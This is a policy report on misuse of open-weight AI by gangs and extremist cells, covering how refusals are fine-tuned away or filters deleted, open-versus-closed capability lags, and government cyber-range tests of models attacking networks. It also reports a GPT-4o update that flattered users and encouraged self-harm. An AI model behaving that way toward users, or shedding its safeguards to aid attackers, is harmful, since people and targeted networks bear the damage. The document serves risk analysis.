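# Open-weight AI in the hands of gangs, extremist cells and other small groups: misuse risks and release policy

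## What is the worry about powerful AI reaching small groups?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers set during training that make up the finished model. Whoever has them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published models this way, and start-ups, universities and hobbyists use them every day. Criminal gangs, militias, cults, extremist cells and lone attackers can download the same models, and nobody can take them back.

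People worry about roughly the following scenario. A developer posts the weights of a capable model on a public site, and copies spread. The developer has trained the model to decline harmful requests, but somebody removes that training, which takes little expertise or money, and posts the altered copy. A small group downloads the altered copy and runs it on its own or rented computers, where the developer cannot see what the group asks for. Most of this has already happened many times. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. How much a dangerous group gains from such a copy remains in dispute.

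### Weights, training and running a model

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines weights as the numerical values that determine how an input, such as a question, becomes an output, such as an answer. Training repeatedly updates those values until the model performs well. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, requires only the weights, a description of the model's structure and a fairly simple program that a competent programmer can write or ask a chatbot to write.

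*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of that time at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that using a finished model is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a powerful model than to build one. A gang is not going to train a leading model from scratch, but it can use one whose developer has published the weights.

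Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on selected data, to make it better at some task or to change how it behaves. It can adapt a model to a rare language or train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model to imitate ChatGPT. They later took their version offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions stayed public.

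People often loosely call all downloadable models "open source". Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term in the lecture *Open Language Models* for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate or study the whole process. Most well-known releases are only open-weight. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's main GPT series, stay on computers that the developer controls or authorises, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some developers use intermediate arrangements, such as allowing only approved researchers to download a model. The important distinction for misuse is whether the public can get the weights, because the weights are enough to run and change the model.

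Licences do little to stop small groups from misusing open-weight models. Many of these models come with terms of use, and some forbid harmful applications or require large companies to sign a separate agreement. A law-abiding firm will read the terms, but an extremist cell planning an attack has little reason to care about breach of contract, and the developer would struggle to detect the breach.

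### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps its model's weights private controls access to the model, so it can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, filter requests and answers, close accounts, fix faults and, if necessary, withdraw the model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe two cases from OpenAI in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as open weights, and people were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced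 them to. People who wanted to use the fault to do harm would have had good reason to keep the old file.

Filters are usually separate programs that a developer adds to a model, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. Seger and colleagues mention that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to get rid of, but fine-tuning often removes them.

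All this makes releasing a model's weights irreversible. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it next year if it turns out to be harmless. Once the weights are public, a hosting site can take the file down, which makes the model harder to find, but every existing copy still works. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) also starts from the point that developers lose control once the weights are out, but argues that governments still have some useful tools.

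Closed models are also vulnerable. Users find prompts that get around their safeguards, customers sometimes remove the safeguards by fine-tuning through the developer's own service, and thieves may steal the weights. The developer of a closed service can usually respond to a failure by banning the account or fixing the flaw, but it loses that ability once the weights are public. Meta meant to restrict LLaMA to researchers who applied for the weights. Within about a week of the announcement in February 2023, people had posted them on several websites, which left Meta in the same position as if it had published them itself.

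In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential misusers into four levels: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI company. They point out that only one person or team at the upper levels needs to properly strip a model of its safeguards, after which everyone below can download the result. This seems to me the most important part of the scenario for small groups, since few of them employ machine-learning engineers.

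In the same framework, however, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, because the largest models need substantial computing power and skill to run. Almost anyone can use a small model stripped of its safeguards, but a very large one is useful only to people who can buy or rent the machines for it.

### Who counts as a small group

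A small group here means a non-state body of one to a few hundred people. A "tribe" means a community that is held together by loyalty and not controlled by any state, and the term does not refer to ethnicity. Most small communities that use open models, including tribes, mean no harm. They want a model that works offline, keeps private records on the premises or handles a language that big companies neglect. Businesses use open models even more widely. CEPA's *The AI Kill Switch Dangerous Chinese Open Source* reports venture capitalists' estimates that up to four in five AI start-ups in the United States depend on open-weight models from China.

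The dangerous minority have different goals, so different model abilities matter to them. A gang wants money, so it will value a tool that makes fraud or extortion cheaper, and it generally wants its victims alive and able to pay. A militia wants to hold territory, so it cares about weapons, logistics, recruitment and intelligence on its rivals. An extremist cell may want attention, casualties or both. A few cults and lone attackers have wanted to kill as many people as possible, and the prospect of retaliation or arrest may not deter them.

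For the most violent of these, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) offers a simple way to break the problem down. Expected harm from catastrophic terrorism is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt works, and severity is the damage if it does. A model could raise the attempt rate by making an attack seem feasible to people who lacked the knowledge to carry one out. It could raise the success rate by helping them plan better. The paper quotes an assessment by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks with limited success, because such weapons are hard to build and use. Their limited success is some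 comfort, but the attempts show that the willingness already exists. If lack of skill has been the main obstacle, a model that supplies skill is a concern.

AI companies have been vague about which of these people they are guarding against. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of a potential attacker from the safety policies of twelve leading developers. Meta writes of "small cells of low or moderate skill actors". OpenAI mentions terrorists and professional hackers. Magic, a smaller company, is unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies don't describe any particular attacker. Zhang proposes that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time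 before they test a model, since a test showing that a lone amateur poses little risk may not show the same for a funded team. Most of the detailed descriptions come from companies that keep their models closed. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax cannot correct a mistake after release, yet they have published very little of this kind.

### How the worry took shape

Two papers from 2023 set out most of the argument. Anderljung and colleagues described a "proliferation problem", in which capabilities that are very expensive to develop can soon spread through publication, imitation or theft, and so reach criminals and others beyond regulators' control. They regarded open release as a public good in many cases, but suggested holding back potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe. Seger and colleagues focused on publication and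 concluded that some highly capable models, probably arriving soon, would be too risky to open, at least initially. Both groups were concerned with future models, and neither thought that those of 2023 posed the most extreme risks.

The releases then kept coming. Lambert's lecture supplies the dates below, except for the last.

| Date | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | United States |
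| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | United States |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral | France |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | United States |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | China |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | China |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | United States |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.AI | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | China |
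| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China |

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights on November 4, about four months after its Kimi K3. The table also shows the centre of activity moving from the United States to China, so a rule that binds only American companies would not cover most of the recent entries.

Governments and international bodies also took up the subject. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepted in *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report on open weights, that wide availability could make it easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) approached the subject through arms control, where diplomats had been discussing for years whether terrorists might get hold of autonomous weapons.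 UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to look beyond that question, with case studies on converted commercial drones and malicious uses of open-source language models. A later analysis by Lopez Conte, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 17, 2026), treats the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors as a growing risk that policy has not kept up with.

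By then the concern had spread beyond people who wanted fewer releases. Z.AI, which publishes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues. It let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, observes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an interviewer that open-weight models could within a year pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). That is one expert's forecast, and the concern among developers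 and institutes does not show that an attack is likely.

### The two claims underneath

The worry depends on two claims about open-weight models. The first is that they stay below the frontier, meaning the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. The second is that they are still capable enough to be dangerous if misused.

The frontier keeps moving, but the level of capability at which a model makes a particular harm feasible (the harm threshold) doesn't necessarily move with it. Suppose open models lag closed ones by nine months, which is within the range of six months to a year that Zhang cites. An ability that closed models first reach in January is then available to anyone by October, however far the best closed models have advanced in the meantime. Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" and wrote of "highly capable" models because a model can fall behind the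 leaders and still be dangerous.

The size of open models' lag behind closed ones therefore matters mainly for timing. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, which they would lose if open models caught up completely. Whether there is much to prepare for depends on how much the models would add to what small groups can do. Even a very good model might add little if these groups are held back by a shortage of materials, money, discipline or practical skill that a download can't supply.

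## How far behind the best models are the ones anyone can download?

By most measures, the best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed model did three to eight months earlier. The range is wide because researchers test different skills, pick different models and count from different dates. The most detailed public tests concern hacking, and the lag there may not match the lag in other fields, such as biology.

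### Counting the days

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score on some test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between them. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the date the open model came out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score.

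In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applies the method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September 2026, 64 days before Moonshot published the Kimi weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model.

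The current lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open model, and then it drops. Lags measured on the day of release are therefore the lowest in each cycle. They are the right figures for working out how much warning defenders had, while the current lag measures how dated the best model available to a gang is now. The release date can also be defined in more than one way. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights, so counting from the launch would cut the lag from 64 days to 52.

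According to Raschka, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the best models when it was released, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175. There is no steady trend in these figures. The strongest American open-weight model is about three months behind the strongest Chinese one, which makes little difference to a criminal who can download either.

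A time lag is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi scored 337. If a closed developer makes an unusually large jump, the best open model can be only three months behind and still be much weaker.

### Britain's hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. Its first public analysis of open models' lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, appeared in July 2026 and covers Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

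The institute first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks testing skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job and little security experience, and the hardest 8 typically require more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

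The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack by itself. The Last Ones, a range with about 20 machines, has a chain of 32 steps and starts after the attacker has gained a foothold. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

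From these results, the institute estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits the newer range better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network fell outside it.

AISI attached several caveats. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because there are fewer of them. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. The networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also didn't tune their set-up to the open models, so the results probably slightly understate what those models can do.

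In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models that came before those jumps, so its results couldn't show how quickly open models would repeat them.

### Kimi K3 and what came after it

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it "significantly below" the latest closed models.

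On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded from this one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

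The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or gaining control over its memory. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

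The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run commands of their choice on the target. Kimi K3 could often do part of the work, but it reached this stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20.

UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a few tests. They also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers can't do that, so the comparison probably understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal relative to closed models with those safeguards on.

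The security company Irregular later ran Kimi K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on this set. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, so open-weight models were about half a year behind on this threshold. Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder set that requires original research on real targets. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about hacking knowledge than about staying reliable over a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

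By September, Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, Anthropic reported (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had announced the same ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Its account deserves some caution because it competes with Z.AI, but researchers at Epoch AI, an independent research group, also used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). An open model could now finish a serious browser attack, only weeks after Kimi K3 had failed on all 41 attempts at code execution, although Kimi K3 was tested on Chrome and with a different goal.

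The latest result is from December 8, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger security. Kimi did so even though Moonshot had cut hacking data from its training (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). One range imitates a small company's network with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are far too few to say that Kimi is better. Neither model completed the hardest range.

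The two Kimi tests used different points of comparison, so they don't show a sudden catch-up. In July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models of that month. In December, K3.1 Pro was level with Mythos 5, a closed model that was already six months old. Mythos 5 came out in June and the K3.1 Pro weights in November, so the lag at release was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while freely available models had become more capable.

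### Estimates beyond hacking

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. AISI found that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but it measured only hacking, so both results can be right.

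An average lag across several models is more reliable than the lag of a single model. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, at 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so taken at face value, the lag could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. The models' scores probably share some of the same error, so their ranking is likely more certain than the margin implies, but a single model's lag stated in days is still less precise than it looks.

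Epoch AI has found longer lags on particular skills. On Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly.

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, took a different route. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is the time closed models need to grow by that ratio:

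lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 0.8 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

The estimated lag depends heavily on the doubling time. If closed models doubled every four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months. Mozilla also estimates that open models are doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would bring them level with closed models in about eleven months if both trends continued. That extrapolation is shaky because the frontier has moved so abruptly.

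CAISI's estimates of the lag are among the longest. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months earlier overall, and one from four months earlier on hacking.

| Source | Published | Ability | Open model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 months |
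| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |
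| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months at release |

### Why the results differ

Old or public tests can make models look closer than they are. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so that test can no longer separate them. Questions from public tests can also leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them. On a public programming test that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 (75.3 against 81.0). On CAISI's own private test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, it was 36 points behind (41.7 against 78.0). The two tests set different tasks, so leaked questions may not explain the whole difference.

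Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of tests can measure the gap over several years. They divide the history of language models into three eras, marked first by larger models, then by step-by-step reasoning, then by agents. A closed developer jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others work out what it did and catch up. By their measurements, open models matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time they had taken in the previous era. But closed developers usually have better models by the time anyone matches that first one.

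The gap also depends on the length of the task. On AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that must get 32 steps right in a row finishes about 72% of its attempts if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, but about 19% if it succeeds 95% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so the effect is usually milder, but it still helps explain why an open model can have nearly as much hacking knowledge as a closed one and complete far fewer attacks.

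Researchers also differ in how hard they try to get the best performance out of a model, a process called elicitation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI supplied. A tester with a few days may miss such improvements. People who download the weights can search for them for months and can also fine-tune the model, so an open model's practical ability may keep rising after testing ends.

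Finally, these measurements count from the date a closed model reaches customers, or at least from when its developer announces it. Raschka points out that developers may have had the same ability in private for some time before that, so the gap between the best existing model and the best downloadable one may be larger than the published lags, though outsiders can't tell by how much. For defenders, however, useful preparation time starts when they get access, because a model that never leaves the laboratory gives them little warning. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

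### Why the gap stays small

Open-weight developers can learn from closed models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A company that doesn't know how Anthropic trained Claude can still collect many of Claude's answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Cloutier and colleagues list distillation as one reason no advance stays secret for long.

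The developer's skill also plays a part. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that model's results more simply, by pointing out that Z.AI is very good at building models and has worked on the GLM series since 2021.

The news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at building attacks than at other tasks. Closed models' safeguards block many answers about attacking software, so a model trained on their answers would gain general skill but much less skill at attacks. Kimi K3 fits this explanation, since it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but GLM-5.2 does not, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier on hacking than overall. The explanation remains a guess. If distillation does matter a lot, closed developers could lengthen the lag by restricting who can use their best models, though they would lose paying customers.

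### What "second-rate" amounts to

The lag varies a lot by kind of work. In the Mozilla report, Kimi K3 ranked first for building websites and was half a point behind the best closed model on a test of command-line work (88.3 against 88.8). It did worse on professional work such as reports and analysis, where the closed model Claude Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which implies that judges comparing the two would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time. Developers ran most of these tests themselves, so the close scores may overstate Kimi's ability. The gap was much larger when models had to find several scattered facts in a very long document, a test on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

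All of this applies to the largest open models, which need expensive machines. On the general index that Mozilla uses, the best model that runs on a single server is ten points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor is 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release.

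A group that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 therefore has roughly the hacking ability that closed models offered in June and the general ability they offered in September. A group with only a gaming computer can probably run something closer to the best models of late 2025.

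## Why might a second-rate model be enough to do serious harm?

A second-rate model can be enough for harms that require only a certain level of ability. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, called the harm threshold, it matters little whether someone else has a better one. Relative strength matters more when the attacker has to beat a defender, who may have a better model.

### Thresholds and contests

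Faked sexual images are a clear case of a harm that requires only a certain level of capability. Once a model can turn a photograph of a classmate into a convincing nude, the abuser does not need a better one. Platforms can use stronger models to find and delete such pictures, but that comes too late if the abuser has already sent them round the school by private message.

Hacking is more like a contest between attacker and defender. An attacker can't use a flaw that has already been repaired, so a company that searches its own software with the best closed model can stay ahead of a gang using a comparable model from last spring, provided it repairs the flaws it finds. But a server that nobody updates gets no harder to break into, so hacking it also requires only a model that is above a certain threshold of ability.

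Fraud has elements of both. A faked voice or message has to fool a particular person, and people don't become much harder to fool each time a developer releases a better model. But the message often has to get past a spam filter, and the payment past a bank's checks, so success also depends on the defender's technology.

The difficulty of growing a pathogen or making a nerve agent comes from biology and chemistry, so it doesn't increase when a stronger model appears. The danger a model poses therefore depends mostly on whether its advice gets a group past the steps where it would previously have failed. Defenders can use better models to look for treatments or suspicious purchases, but testing and manufacturing a treatment takes far longer than sending out a software update.

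*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) draws a similar distinction for AI applications in general. Latecomers catch up on tasks that have a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth almost nothing. In zero-sum competition, such as high-speed trading, a tiny lead can bring large rewards. Image abuse is already near its ceiling, while breaking into a well-defended bank is more like trading.

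### How a capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues start from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. Over that period, chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for this kind of task about every nine months. Together those rates imply a roughly 160-fold fall in cost over four years, reasonably close to the actual fall of about 200-fold.

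They write the relationship as

p = f(i)

where p is the model's performance, i is the money spent on computing for training, and f improves over time. The improvement has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead and usually reach new capabilities first.

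Their example follows a "Capability X" through three kinds of developer. The largest spender is the first to train a model that has it, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual. By then the largest spender has a much better model, but the individual still has Capability X. That is welcome if X is the ability to write a passable novel, but dangerous if it is the ability to find exploitable flaws in hospital software, even though the individual ranks low among AI developers.

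That basic example assumes that people only use models they trained themselves. With open weights, the individual gets Capability X as soon as the medium-sized company publishes its model. A small group therefore only has to wait for one well-funded developer to catch up and publish, which currently takes months.

After a dangerous capability is discovered, society has a chance to act before it spreads to people who would misuse it. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period. For hacking, AISI calls it "preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

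Defenders can have much less time to prepare than the lag between closed and open models. Suppose open models match a closed model's new hacking ability after five months, but defenders only get access to the closed model after one month, leaving them four. An organisation that needs three months to find and repair its flaws will finish with a month to spare, and one that needs six will be exposed for two months. Preparation can also start late because nobody has noticed the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

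Withholding a model can also delay some attackers more than others, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the effect separately for each actor. A rival AI company might reproduce an unpublished model in a few months, while a cult with no engineers would have to wait until somebody published one. Withholding could then give defenders a lot of extra time against the cult but very little against the company. If a comparable model is already available for download, withholding gives them hardly any extra time against either. The paper cites Shevlane and Dafoe, who argued that the effect of publishing AI research depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can turn it into a working fix.

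### Turning months into ability

The task lengths that METR measures allow a rough conversion from a lag in months to what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time skilled people need. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

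Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. If H is the frontier horizon, L the lag and D the doubling time, then

open model's horizon = H × 2^(−L/D)

With a four-month lag this comes to 27 × 2^(−4/3.6), or about 12.5 hours, which is 46% of the frontier length.

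This figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it directly. It assumes that the horizon has grown at a steady rate, that open models trail by four months on these tasks, and that an open model that matches an older closed model overall also matches its horizon. A two-month lag would leave the open model at 68% of the frontier horizon, and an eight-month lag at 21%. Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 between closed and open models would put it at 57%, or 15.5 hours.

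Suppose a harmful job would take a skilled person 20 hours. On these assumptions, the frontier passed that point about six weeks ago, and the best open model will reach it in about ten weeks. The frontier will have reached 43-hour jobs by then, but this job will still take a skilled person 20 hours. When a harm has a fixed threshold, an open model can therefore reach it while still at only 46% of the frontier.

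*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under various ways of handling uncertainty in the human times. A change of that size would leave the open model's time horizon at 42% to 50% of the frontier model's. The horizons themselves were much less certain. One plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the frontier figure of 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If the error affects both models equally, the percentage stays the same even though the hours change.

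Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Halving a model's time horizon therefore reduces its capability only a little when the horizon is a few minutes, and probably rather more when it is many hours.

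The larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they mostly involve software, machine learning and security. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Breaking into an unfamiliar company's network is messy work too, so a horizon of 12.5 hours on METR's scale doesn't mean that a gang can hand a model a day and a half of its own work.

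A model's average success rate can conceal many tasks that it completes reliably. METR looked at tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike an employer, who needs the whole job done, a criminal can often choose targets and methods that suit the model.

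An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by running it more times. On AISI's simulated networks, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, so one Opus run cost as much as 71 DeepSeek runs. If an attack works one time in ten, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, though repetition doesn't help with a step that the model can never do. Repetition helps when failures are easy to recognise and have little consequence for the attacker, as is often the case when someone is testing attacks on a private copy of a program. It helps less against a live network, where failed attempts may set off alarms, and less still in a laboratory, where each failure can use up weeks and scarce materials.

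### Many groups, small chances

Similar arithmetic applies to the number of people who might attempt an attack. Let N be the number of groups that hold a capable model and p the chance that any one of them carries out a serious attack in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that every group refrains or fails. If p is 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 10% with 10,000 groups and about 63% with 100,000.

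| Chance per group per year | 10,000 groups | 100,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

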